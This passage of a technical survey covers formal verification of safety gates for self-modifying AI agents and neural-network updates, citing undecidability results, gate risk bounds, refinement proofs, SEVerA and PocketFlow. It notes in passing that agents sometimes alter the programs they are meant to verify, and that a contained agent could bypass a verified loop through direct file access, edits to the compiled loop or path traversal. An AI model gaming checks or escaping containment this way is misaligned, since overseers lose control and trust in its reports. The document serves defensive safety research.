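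How much this matters depends on who writes the candidates. Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but a proposer can choose to write programs that are easy to check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how one can build infinitely many systems with a given property from a finite set of components that provably have it and operations that provably preserve it.

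They also describe a filter for models that nobody can analyse. A judge program checks each output, and the system replaces any that fail with a harmless default. Any model that always finishes running will then produce only outputs that pass the check. The shop could similarly use a refund tool that pays only after a recorded identity check, whatever the workflow does. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part. They also warn that placing a filtered model in a loop, as agents do, can break the guarantee, because the judge checks single outputs and not the whole run.

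A filter rewrites the program rather than just accepting or rejecting it. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, characterises exactly which security policies such rewriting can enforce.

### Is verifiably safe general AI impossible?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from these theorems, arguing in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no system can be both general and persistently certifiable as safe. The paper's central theorem is about an update rule Φ that turns any program x into its next version Φ(x). Under mild conditions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether the update preserves x's safety status. The proof, which is correct, applies Rice's theorem to the property "safety status survives the update".

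Gumbau Mezquita then infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be persistently certified. This does not follow, because a proof about a particular program may still be possible even though no algorithm works for every program.

Suppose "safe" means that an agent answers every request and never pays a refund before an identity check. Each version also reports a version number when asked. If the number is even, the update rule adds two to it and changes nothing else. If it is odd, the rule makes the next version pay refunds without checks. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, since it keeps some programs safe and makes others unsafe. But if a safe agent starts at 0, its later versions report 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet a two-line induction proves that every version is safe.

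That agent is trivial, and nobody would call it general. But Gumbau Mezquita's definition of generality requires unrestricted self-modification, so it excludes any system whose every update must pass a gate. The conclusion therefore has little to do with how capable a gated system could be.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that nobody can recompute a certificate before the change takes effect, when it would be used for gating. But a gate can examine the candidate's code while the current version keeps running. The paper itself describes systems that halt after each change and wait for a new verdict, with the delay as the tradeoff.

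Another of the paper's theorems, which deserves more weight, is that any checker that observes behaviour on a finite set of inputs, and accepts whatever behaves correctly there, will accept a system that behaves badly on all other inputs. This is a fair warning about test suites, but it doesn't apply to a checker that reads code. For example, if the only instruction that pays money runs directly after a successful identity check, a short proof can show that every possible customer must pass the check before being paid.

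Because of the same distinction, an AI supervisor can be less general than the AI it supervises. A small proof checker, for example, can check a proof that it could never have found. This answers the worry that the supervisor would have to be so general that it needed a supervisor of its own.

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) also disputes a sweeping use of Rice's theorem in a 2021 argument by Alfonseca and colleagues. Fox finds that the theorem cannot settle in general whether we can decide if an arbitrary machine is, for example, contained or moral.

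So verifiably safe general AI is not ruled out, but these replies do not show that anyone can build it, because a useful general system might have no safety property that is both worth having and feasible to prove.

### When small risks add up

A gate that is allowed to make mistakes has a different problem, because it has many chances to make one over a long run of updates. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a gate can keep its total risk finite and still accept good updates forever. Here a "good" update is any safe one, whether or not it improves anything.

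Let δₙ be the gate's false acceptance rate at update n, and let TPRₙ be its true acceptance rate. Scrivens sets two joint conditions:

- finite total risk: δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … < ∞
- unlimited accepted updates: TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … = ∞

If mistakes are independent, no single δₙ equals 1, and the total risk is finite, the gate has some chance of never accepting a bad candidate, though that chance can be small. The condition on accepted updates rules out a gate that eventually rejects everything.

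A gate's acceptance rates for good and bad candidates are linked because it applies the same rule to both. It accepts a candidate when certain features, such as test scores, fall in some region. Suppose no combination of feature values is more than K times as likely for a good candidate as for a bad one. Then the gate accepts good candidates at most K times as often as bad ones. If it accepts at most a fraction δ of bad candidates, the fraction of good candidates it accepts (TPR) is at most K·δ.

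Often the ratio has no upper limit, because extremely high scores may come almost entirely from good candidates. Scrivens therefore uses Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, which requires only that the average of some power α of the ratio be finite, where α > 1 and the average is over bad candidates. It gives

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β, with β = (α − 1)/α.

The constant C depends on α and on how different good and bad candidates are. Since β is below 1, the true acceptance rate may fall more slowly than the false one, but it must still fall.

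If δₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/n², total risk stays finite. With α = 3, β is 2/3, so TPRₙ is at most a constant multiple of 1/n^(4/3). These bounds have a finite sum, so the expected number of good updates the gate ever accepts is finite. Scrivens proves the same for any schedule with δₙ ≤ c/nᵖ and p > 1, if the average above is finite for a large enough α. Requiring several classifiers to agree does not change this result, because the group is itself a rule with its own acceptance region.

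### A million updates

Scrivens also gives the exact maximum for a fixed number of updates N and a total risk B, in a model where each candidate receives one score. Bad candidates' scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, and good candidates' scores follow one centred on Δ, both with a standard deviation of 1. Δ is called the separation. The most good updates any gate can accept is

U(N, B) = N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ),

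where Φ(x) is now the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x.

With a million updates, a total risk of 1 and a separation of 1, the best plan spreads the risk evenly, giving each update a false acceptance rate of one in a million. A bad candidate scores above 4.75 about once in a million times, so the gate sets its threshold there. A good candidate must score 3.75 above its own average to pass, which happens about 87 times in a million, so the gate accepts about 87 good updates.

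This figure assumes that all million candidates are good, while a total risk of 1 means one expected mistake if all million are bad. If half are good and half are bad, the gate accepts about 44 good updates and makes half a mistake on average.

The ceiling on good updates rises slowly with the length of the run, N. It is about 9 when N is 100, 18 when N is 1,000, and 33 when N is 10,000. It grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed positive power of N.

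The impossibility theorem also has an exception. If δₙ = 1/(n ln² n) from the second update onwards, total risk is still finite, but the individual risks shrink so slowly that the inequality no longer forces the sum of accepted updates to be finite. In the bell-curve model, the best gate then meets both conditions. Scrivens acknowledges the exception but regards schedules in which risk shrinks faster as the ones relevant in practice. The finite ceiling still applies, so good updates can continue to get through, but very slowly.

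### The kind of gate or what it sees?

Scrivens concludes that gates should rely on verification rather than classification. Scrivens's main example of a verifier starts from a neural network with a measured safety margin m and a bound L on how much its behaviour can change per unit of change in its weights. The verifier accepts any candidate whose weights are within m/L of the original weights. If the bound is correct, the verifier never accepts a candidate that is unsafe on the scenarios used to measure the margin.

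Scrivens credits this verifier with about 500,000 good updates in a million, compared with 87 for a classifier. The larger figure holds only if the verifier accepts half the candidates. The comparison also depends on the information available to each gate.

The impossibility theorem assumes that good and bad candidates overlap, meaning that if good candidates sometimes show a set of features, bad candidates sometimes show it too. This cannot hold for a candidate's complete weights if safety is a fixed fact about them, because the same weights can't be both safe and unsafe. Overlap appears when the gate checks only a summary. For example, a gate that checks chat lengths and ratings may get the same numbers from a harmless shortcut and from the refund shortcut, while a gate that checks the workflow can detect the missing step.

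The distance rule is a yes-or-no rule applied to weights. The theorem does not apply to it because the theorem's assumption fails for the information the rule uses, but verifiers are still subject to the inequality. Scrivens's formula shows how much difference information makes. The table gives the ceiling for a million updates and a total risk of 1.

| Separation Δ | Good updates accepted, at most |
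|---|---|
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | about 2,950 |
| 3 | about 39,800 |
| 4 | about 226,000 |
| 5 | about 597,000 |

At a separation of 5, the best classifier exceeds the verifier's 500,000. A gate can increase the separation by running more tests. If one test gives a separation of 1, the average of 25 independent tests gives 5.

The experiments in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) have a similar difficulty. The main test system was a simulated robot controller with 240 weights. Scrivens tested the classifiers on random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight, about 19% of which were safe, and the verifier on changes about thirty times smaller. The verifier accepted all 500 of its changes, and all were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well. For changes as large as those used to test the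 classifiers, the verifier accepts fewer than one in a million.

The verifier also had the measured margin and the bound L, which the classifiers lacked. When Scrivens gave three other gates access to the full safety simulation, two of them accepted some safe updates and no unsafe ones. They could do this because they were in effect running the simulation that defined safety.

One result does support Scrivens's conclusion. Classifiers that received all 240 weights also did badly. One neural network classified its 1,000 training examples perfectly, but in the test its false acceptance rates added up to 52 and its true acceptance rates to 66. Random decisions would have given equal totals. The impossibility theorem does not explain this failure, since safe and unsafe examples do not overlap when all the weights are given. More likely, 1,000 examples were too few to learn the boundary between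 safe and unsafe in 240 dimensions.

The verifier did not have to learn that boundary, because it used a calculated limit on how far each step could safely go. This is an advantage, but the steps are very small and the calculation requires a trustworthy bound. For the language models in Scrivens's experiments, that bound is only an estimate.

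## Formal proofs about changes to code and agents

A bound on how far a network's weights have moved can limit how much its behaviour changes. The size of a code edit gives no similar limit, since deleting one line of the refund agent's workflow can remove the identity check. A gate on code changes therefore needs a proof about what the new program can do.

### Refinement

Researchers who verify distributed systems compare programs by their traces. A trace is the sequence of externally visible actions in one run, without the internal steps. As Attie (2008), in *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems*, explains, an implementation A counts as correct with respect to a specification B if every trace of A is also a trace of B:

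traces(A) ⊆ traces(B)

A is then a refinement of B. The reference B can be the incumbent or a small machine that produces exactly the permitted sequences of actions.

For the refund agent, let the visible actions in a chat be verify (a successful identity check), lookup (fetching the order), refund and reply. The rule on a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, a₃, … is:

if aᵢ = refund, then aⱼ = verify for some j < i.

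A machine with two states expresses the same rule. It starts in state U (unverified), and verify moves it to state V (verified). Lookup and reply are possible in both states and don't change the state, but refund is possible only in V.

Nobody can list all the traces of an agent that handles chats of any length, so a proof usually goes step by step, with a forward simulation. This is a relation between the candidate's states and the reference's states that meets three conditions:

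1. Every starting state of the candidate has a related starting state in the reference.
2. Whenever the candidate takes a visible action, the reference can take the same action from the related state, perhaps with some internal steps, and the two end in related states again.
3. Whenever the candidate takes an internal step, the reference can reach a related state by internal steps or by standing still.

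If such a relation exists, induction over the steps of a run shows that every trace of the candidate is a trace of the reference.

The incumbent verifies the customer, looks up the order, pays and replies. One candidate looks up the order first, so it can turn away late returns before asking for identification. The other, the shortcut, pays as soon as it has a valid order number. In both, a customer who fails the identity check gets only a reply.

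| Candidate | Position in the workflow | Related state | Next action | Possible in that state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered | Start | U | lookup | Yes |
| Reordered | Order found | U | verify | Yes, moves to V |
| Reordered | Identity confirmed | V | refund | Yes |
| Reordered | Refund paid | V | reply | Yes |
| Shortcut | Start | U | lookup | Yes |
| Shortcut | Order number valid | U | refund | No |

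The reordered workflow passes. The shortcut fails at its second action and produces a counterexample, "lookup, refund", which the proposer can use to repair the workflow.

### Which reference?

The reordered workflow would fail if the reference were the incumbent, because the incumbent never looks up an order before verifying the customer. An update that refines the incumbent can remove behaviour but never add any. Refinement is transitive, so after any number of such updates the agent can do only what the first version could. Using the incumbent as the reference suits updates that only make the code faster or tidier, and nobody has to write a specification, but the agent could never learn to handle a new kind of request.

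When the reference is a specification, the gate allows any new behaviour the specification permits, so its protection depends on the specification being complete. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* uses a retail policy that requires the agent to confirm the user's identity before starting any task. In one test, an agent with a guardrail called DynaGuard looked up a camera order for a customer it had not authenticated and disclosed the details. The reordered workflow could do the same. A gate that required refinement of the incumbent would have blocked that workflow, even if nobody had thought about disclosure.

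The paper's formal version of the policy also requires that the authenticated user own the order. The refund rule above lacks this condition, so a thief could verify his own identity and collect the refund on someone else's order. An operator could guard against such gaps by automatically accepting refinements of the incumbent and having a person reread the specification whenever an update adds behaviour.

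### What refinement keeps and what it can break

Refinement preserves safety properties in the technical sense, which require that something bad never happens. A trace that violates such a property does so at a definite point, and nothing later in the trace can undo the violation. If the bad event appears in no trace of the reference, it appears in no trace of the candidate.

Refinement doesn't preserve liveness properties, which say that something good eventually happens, such as every customer getting an answer, because an agent that never does anything refines every specification. To fix this, Attie marks some runs of each system as live and requires every live trace of the candidate to be a live trace of the reference. Liveness is defined by a list of pairs, each made up of a "red" and a "green" set of states. A run is live if, for every pair whose red states it visits infinitely often,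 it also visits the green states infinitely often. In the shop, there could be one pair per request, with red for "still open" and green for "settled". Attie extends forward simulation to cover these pairs.

A candidate can break confidentiality without producing a forbidden trace. Suppose the shop secretly flags customers it suspects of fraud, and the specification lets the agent end any chat with either "Have a nice day" or "Thank you for your patience". If a candidate uses the second phrase only for flagged customers, a fraudster can tell from the last line whether the shop suspects him. Each run is acceptable by itself, and the leak appears only when one compares runs. Properties of a whole set of runs are called hyperproperties, and *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) credits McLean with showing that refinement does not preserve security properties of this kind.

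A forward simulation gives more protection than trace inclusion alone. The same paper reports that a forward simulation is enough to preserve certain information-flow properties, such as non-interference, which means that secrets don't affect what outsiders see. Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021), in *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation*, found that forward simulation is not enough to preserve all hyperproperties when runs can be infinite, and proved that adding a progress condition makes it enough.

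These theorems don't help with the farewell phrases, though. They compare the two systems after somebody has fixed how each one makes its open choices, and a system could choose its phrase by looking at the flag. The specification therefore never had the kind of confidentiality that the theorems preserve. To have it, the specification would need to fix the phrase or explicitly require that the flag not influence it.

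### The proposer supplies the proof

A gate can require whoever proposes an update to supply the proof. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced proof-carrying code for a similar problem, in which an operating-system kernel has to determine whether a program from an untrusted source is safe to run. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the program's supplier must attach a proof that the program obeys it.

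The policy has three parts. The first is a procedure that reads a program and computes a logical statement, the safety predicate, which implies that the program never breaks the rules. The second is a set of axioms for proving such statements. The third is a precondition that the kernel guarantees when it starts the program. In one example, the kernel gives the program the address of a table entry containing a tag and a data word. The program may read both but may write only the data word, and only if the tag is not zero.

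The kernel recomputes the safety predicate from the code it receives, then checks that the attached proof proves that predicate. A proposer therefore can't get a harmless program approved and then swap in another, because the new code yields a new predicate and the old proof fails unless the new code is also safe. Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the recipient has to trust only the simple program that validates proofs and the soundness of its own policy.

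Necula and Lee tested the idea on network packet filters, small programs that decide which network traffic to pass on. Each proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds to check and needed checking only once, after which the filter ran without further safety checks. They fully automated the search for proofs for these filters, which contain no loops, but saw automating it in general as one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. Adding run-time checks can make the proof easier. For example, the refund agent's code could test for a recorded identity check directly before the agent pays.

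Language models have since made proofs much easier to produce. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the theories, proofs and code. No human reviewed the code or proofs. The project accepts them only because a proof assistant or a verified checker does. People set the goals and review the specifications.

A self-modifying agent can also be used with a proof checker that doesn't verify the modifications. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), an agent that proves theorems may change its own workflow and tools. A fixed runtime outside the agent rechecks every proof in Lean and ignores the agent's reports about itself, so the agent can't get credit for a theorem it hasn't proved. But the proofs are about mathematics and don't establish whether the new version of the agent is safe.

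*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) applies proofs to an agent's actions rather than to its program. With each action covered by an agreed policy, the agent submits a short certificate that the action complies. The verifier can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation or seeing all of its private data. The method does not restrict how the agent works internally, so it would still apply after any self-update. However, it requires a certificate for every covered action, while proof-carrying code needs one proof per program.

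### SEVerA: proofs that survive retraining

An agent's program calls a language model, and nobody can prove in advance what the model will write. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, deal with this by wrapping every model call in code that they can verify. The proposer is a language model called the planner, which writes candidate agents in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The user supplies a condition Φ on the input x and a condition Ψ on the output. The verifier has to prove, for the candidate agent f,

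for every x, Φ(x) implies Ψ(x, f(x)).

The system works in four stages:

1. The planner defines the model calls it wants to use. Each has its own contract, a small program that writes the prompt, and a fallback, which is ordinary code containing no model. Dafny must prove that the fallback meets the contract.
2. The planner writes a complete agent from these wrapped calls and a library of ordinary functions.
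3. Dafny tries to prove that the agent meets the user's specification, taking the contracts as given. If it fails, the planner receives the failing program paths and tries again.
4. Training adjusts the weights of the models inside the accepted agent to raise its score on the task.

The system repeats these stages, collects the verified agents and returns the one with the highest score.

A wrapped call prompts the model and tests its output against the contract. If the test fails, the call adds the failed conditions to the prompt and tries again, up to five times in the experiments. If every attempt fails, it returns the fallback's output.

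The proof that a wrapped call always meets its contract has two cases. Either the output passed the test, or it came from the fallback, which Dafny has already verified. The test is exact because contracts cannot contain "for all" or "there exists", so a program can evaluate them. Neither case depends on the model's weights, so the contract holds for all weights, and so does any proof about the agent that relies only on the contracts. Retraining can change how often the fallback runs but cannot lead to a violation of the specification.

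In a small example, the task is to recover the hidden formula √(1.23x) from noisy data. The specification requires, for x ≥ 0, that the answer be at least x^0.8 when x ≤ 1 and at least √x when x ≥ 1. The planner first proposed a·x + b, with a neural network choosing a and b between 0 and 1. Dafny correctly rejected this because the network could choose zero for both. The planner then proposed a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. Every choice in those ranges meets the specification, so Dafny accepted it before any training. Training then produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, very close to the true formula.

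Banerjee and colleagues compared SEVerA with the best existing method for each of several tasks.

| Task | SEVerA's success rate | Best baseline | SEVerA's violations | Baseline's violations | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 97.0% | 86.9% | 0% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench | 89.1% | 81.6% | 0% | 8.2% | 7.9% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 66.0% | 44.7% | 0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Retail customer service | 53.6% | 42.2% | 0% | 0% | 15.6% |
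| Airline customer service | 52.6% | 39.4% | 0% | 0% | 21.6% |

In the first two tasks, the agent adds annotations that help Dafny verify a given program. The specification forbids any other change because agents sometimes alter the program they are supposed to prove correct. In GSM-Symbolic, the agent answers school math word problems with a formula.

SEVerA's construction implies zero violations, so finding none mainly confirms that the implementation works. It also shows only that the specification was met. For GSM-Symbolic, the specification requires a well-formed formula, not a correct one, and about a third of SEVerA's formulas were wrong.

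More surprisingly, the proofs did not reduce performance. The same search without the specification reached only 44.7% on the airline tasks, with violations in 25.5% of cases. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to ruling out shortcuts, which pushes the planner towards better programs. But the test sets are small. The airline set has 38 tasks once the training tasks and worked examples are removed, so the gap between 52.6% and 39.4% is the difference between 20 tasks and 15.

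The customer-service baseline, Agent-C from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, also had no violations. It checks each tool call against rules about the order of calls, and SEVerA uses the same checker in its specification. SEVerA's proof adds a guarantee that a newly written agent cannot skip the checker, which a gate needs when agents rewrite their own programs. The fallback in these tasks is to transfer the customer to a person, so some of the safety comes from handing the work over.

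Only two kinds of task tested whether the guarantee survives training. On GSM-Symbolic, training raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0% with no violations, and the formula-recovery tasks also involved training. Banerjee and colleagues did not train the customer-service agents, because the long conversations made it too expensive, or the Dafny agents, whose model has inaccessible weights. The theorem covers those cases too, but it rests on several components that the proof takes on trust:

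- the Dafny verifier, and the translator that turns verified Dafny code into the Python code that runs;
- the library functions, each of which must fulfil its contract, always finish and have no side effects;
- the axioms about those functions;
- the checkers that the specification uses, such as Agent-C's.

These assumptions can fail. Under one library contract, the square root r of x satisfies r · r = x exactly, but no finite decimal does so for x = 2. An axiom for the customer-service tasks treats every transfer of a customer to a person as compliant with the policy. If a shop forbade such transfers before an identity check, the proof would still succeed, but using the fallback before that check would break the rule.

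### PocketFlow: a proof about the software around the model

SEVerA needs a new proof whenever the agent's program changes. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) instead verifies the framework through which an agent acts, and assumes nothing about what the AI will try to do. Moon and Varshney chose PocketFlow, a minimal framework that runs an agent as a graph. Each node does a piece of work and emits an action, and a dispatch loop follows the edge labeled with that action to the next node.

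The Dafny model represents the AI as a procedure with no body. The only guarantee about its output is that it is one of four kinds of action, so the proof must hold for every value the AI could return. The proof uses a forward simulation between an abstract specification and a model of the dispatch loop. Each step of the loop must match a step of the specification with the same action and a corresponding effect on the outside world, and the loop step must be safe whenever the specification step is. If the specification is safe for every sequence of actions, so is the loop. A forbidden action produces an event with no effect.

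The policy has three rules. The agent may read only files inside its workspace, may call only tools on an approved list, and must stop after a fixed number of steps.

A self-improving agent can therefore change its weights, prompts or memories without a new proof, because the existing one covers every action they could lead to, but a change to the dispatch loop requires a new proof. Adding a tool means extending the approved list, which changes the policy, and the proof does not show whether that change is wise. These three rules also would not stop the refund shortcut. If the refund tool is on the list, the verified loop will call it even for a customer nobody has identified. Somebody would have to add a rule about identity, which the method could handle because it allows any condition on actions, their arguments and the system's state.

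The guarantee also requires that every effect on the outside world pass through the verified loop. Python code that opens a file directly would bypass the loop. An agent that could edit the compiled loop could also bypass it, so the compiled loop belongs in the protected layer. Moon and Varshney assume that Dafny, its compiler and the code that turns the model's text into an action are correct, and they do not model timing, concurrency or hardware faults. They also warn that if the agent is permitted to run any shell command, the guarantee is only as strong as the limits on that command. The guarantee cannot cover properties such as truthfulness, because they depend on what the agent's words mean.

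Even a simple rule can allow more when stated formally than it does in English. The theorem expresses "inside the workspace" by requiring the file's path to start with the workspace's path. The path "/shop/../payroll" starts with "/shop" but leads out of it, so it would pass the check unless something else resolves it first.

### Specifications that cannot fail

AI agents wrote both the PocketFlow specification and the proof. The specification might therefore merely describe what the code already does, in which case the proof would succeed whether or not the code is safe. Moon and Varshney's main defence is an information barrier. The step that writes the safety property has access to the interface and a general template but not the implementation. Later steps have access to the implementation but cannot weaken the property.

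Three further tests must succeed before the final verification:

- Resolution: the Dafny files parse and pass type checking within 30 seconds.
- Vacuity: the system removes almost all the content of the proof, and verification must then fail.
- Discrimination: a language model plants a plausible error in the proof file, and verification must again fail.

Moon and Varshney ran the process on two agents, each with and without the barrier. Every part passed all three tests, and Dafny completed every proof in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the graph.

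One of those proofs was nearly worthless. The second agent searched a collection of documents and was allowed to read only certain ones, but the template had fields only for tool calls and approved tools, not for documents. With the barrier in place, the AI treated reading a document as a tool call, so the rule still restricted something. Without the barrier, it left the list of tool calls empty because the agent had none. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true automatically, and nothing in the specification restricted which documents the agent read. In the same way, "every refund follows an identity check" is true of any model of the shop in which refunds never happen.

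The three tests missed this because they examine a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety rule applies to something that can occur. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) suggests a related practice for systems that keep changing. At each release, the gate checks whether the original safety rules still hold without modification, and every new rule must come with deliberately broken models that the checker rejects. For the document agent, a suitable broken model would read a forbidden document. The empty rule would have accepted that model, which would have exposed the problem. But this works only if the fault is in the behaviour that the rule is meant to govern. Moon and Varshney planted their errors in the proof file, where the empty rule could not affect the result.

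## Formal proofs about changes to a neural network's weights

SEVerA's contracts and PocketFlow's verified loop hold whatever the model's weights are, but they can enforce only what a program can test from outside. Some properties belong to the network itself, such as how reliably it recognises a forged identity document, and retraining can damage them in ways a reviewer can't see by reading the update. If the refund agent drops the identity check by editing its workflow, a reviewer can see that the step is missing, but if it learns to skip the check by training on highly rated chats, the update is a long list of small numerical changes, none of which individually represents skipping the check. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* that a change to a program often touches only a small part of it, while most updates to a network alter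 weights across one or many layers.

A proof about a weight update has to be about what the network computes. Researchers have compared the old and new networks directly, reused the old network's proof to check the new one faster, and proved in advance that every network whose weights fall within a given region has the safety property.

### Comparing the old and new networks

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants and usually applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A verifier takes a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, bounds that contain every output the network could produce from them.

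Let f be the old network and g the new one. They are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs X if

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes specifying what a network should do as a difficult problem that is "at most partially solved". Equivalence between the old and new networks is easier to write down because the old network serves as the specification.

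Differential verification bounds the difference between two networks' outputs by tracking it from layer to layer. This gives tighter bounds than bounding each network separately and subtracting, which ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. Suppose f(x) = ReLU(2x), g(x) = ReLU(2.1x) and x lies between 0 and 1. The outputs of f lie between 0 and 2 and those of g between 0 and 2.1, so separate bounds allow a difference of up to 2.1. The true difference is never more than 0.1, because both networks receive the same x. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives the extreme case of two identical networks, where the tracked difference stays at exactly zero but separate bounds fail to prove that the outputs match.

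Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, does this with zonotopes. A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, so two values that depend on the same unknown vary together. For ε-equivalence, VeryDiff's median speedup over other verifiers was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, it was more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier.

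The method did not help to prove that two networks always choose the same class. A proof that their scores differ by at most ε doesn't guarantee the same choice when the top two scores are closer than 2ε. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose requiring agreement only where the classification is confident. For this weaker property, VeryDiff certified 327% more cases than α,β-CROWN, but the guarantee's usefulness depends on how accurate the network's confidence is. Deciding either form of equivalence is coNP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

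Equivalence suits updates that are meant to leave behaviour unchanged. *SimCert* (2026) applies the same definition to a network and its compressed copy, with a probabilistic certificate. Equivalence suits retraining less well, because retraining is meant to change behaviour and an equivalent network keeps the old one's faults. A gate would have to limit X to the inputs on which behaviour should stay the same. It should also compare each candidate with a fixed original, so that small differences don't add up over many updates.

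### Reusing the old proof

When there is a written property, the gate can verify the new network against it directly. This can take a lot of computation, because a verifier normally starts from scratch after even a slight change. Ugare and colleagues' tool, IVAN, reuses part of the earlier verification.

IVAN builds on branch and bound. The verifier first calculates a rough bound on the network's output. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier picks one ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is negative and one where it isn't. In each case the ReLU is linear, so the bound gets tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a real counterexample, and the splits form a tree.

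In Ugare and colleagues' small example, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and the property is that its output plus 14 is never negative. The first lower bound on this sum is −7, which is too low to prove the property. After four splits, the tree has nine nodes, each requiring a bound, and the proof is complete. Checking the updated network from scratch also takes nine bounds. If the verifier starts from the old tree, it has to bound only the five final cases. If it also removes splits that achieved little the first time, it needs only three bounds.

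IVAN uses the old tree only as a guide to where to split. It recalculates every bound on the new network, so a bad split slows verification but can't produce a false proof. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as the baseline for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS-XU, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions.

Other kinds of reuse help when the network stays fixed and the questions change, as when a gate checks one candidate against many rules. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses combinations of cases that the verifier ruled out while answering earlier questions. Another technique stores a "template", a range of intermediate values from which the rest of the network provably gives the right answer. A later question whose values fall inside the template needs no further work. But a template must be wide enough to cover many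 questions and narrow enough for the proof to succeed. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that this is sometimes impossible, and that templates could slow verification down. Their own method, which drops templates where they are unlikely to help, was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method. The networks in their study of these limits had seven layers of 200 neurons.

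These savings are useful, but they don't make it feasible to verify a large model. A gate that runs verification after every update also can't reject a bad candidate until somebody has paid to train it.

### Certifying a region of weights in advance

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do the proof before training begins. They look for a region T of possible weights, containing the incumbent's weights θ, in which every network has the required property. They call it a locally invariant domain. Let φ(θ′, x, y) be 1 if the network with weights θ′ gets example x wrong, where y is the right answer, and 0 otherwise. T must be connected and satisfy

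E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ e for every θ′ in T,

where E is the average over the kind of data the network will meet and e is the error the operator allows. The method works for other bounded scores in place of φ.

Any training method may then propose new weights. If they fall outside T, the gate replaces them with the nearest point inside T, rather than rejecting them as other gates would. When T is a box, with a lower and upper limit for each weight, the gate only has to clip each weight to its limits. For example, if a weight's limits are 0.40 and 0.60 and training moves it to 0.73, the gate sets it to 0.60. The guarantee doesn't depend on the training data or the algorithm, so it would hold even if somebody had poisoned the data. But the clipping and the stored limits have to be in the protected layer.

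A region that contains only θ also meets the definition, but it permits no updates. The practical problem is to find a large region and prove that it contains no bad network.

#### Bounds for a whole box of networks

Nobody can test every network in a box, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation. They fix an example and let the weights vary. If an input of 3 is multiplied by a weight between 1.9 and 2.1, the product lies between 5.7 and 6.3. The verifier computes such intervals layer by layer to get a lower and upper bound on each output score. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once.

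Suppose a shop's network scores a forged document as "forged" or "genuine". If every network in the box gives "forged" at least 2.1 and "genuine" at most 1.9, they all classify the document correctly. If the upper bound for "genuine" is instead 2.3, the verifier counts the document as an error, even if no network in the box misclassifies it. The share of examples that pass is therefore a guaranteed minimum accuracy for every network in the box, measured on all the examples checked.

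The minimum is often pessimistic because interval arithmetic does not track whether two quantities have a common source. If h lies between 5.7 and 6.3, then h − h is zero, but interval arithmetic gives anything from −0.6 to 0.6. Zonotopes track such dependencies and could also describe the region of weights, but they require more computation. The pessimism grows with the depth and width of the network. Uncertainty in early layers passes through all the later ones, so in a deep network the early layers may end up with almost no freedom to change.

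#### Enlarging the box

To find a large box, the method adjusts the limits α of the box T(α) to maximise

size of T(α) + λ · (e − worst-case average error over T(α)).

The multiplier λ sets the penalty for exceeding the error limit e. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the box to raise this total and adjusting λ, which increases when the worst-case error exceeds e. Because accuracy changes in jumps, the search uses a smooth substitute, the probability the network assigns to the right answer. The certificate computed afterwards uses actual accuracy.

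Boxes from early in the search left more room to learn the next task than the largest box did. The search enlarged the box by widening the limits on weights that hardly affected the output, while allowing almost no change to the weights that affected it most. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them during training.

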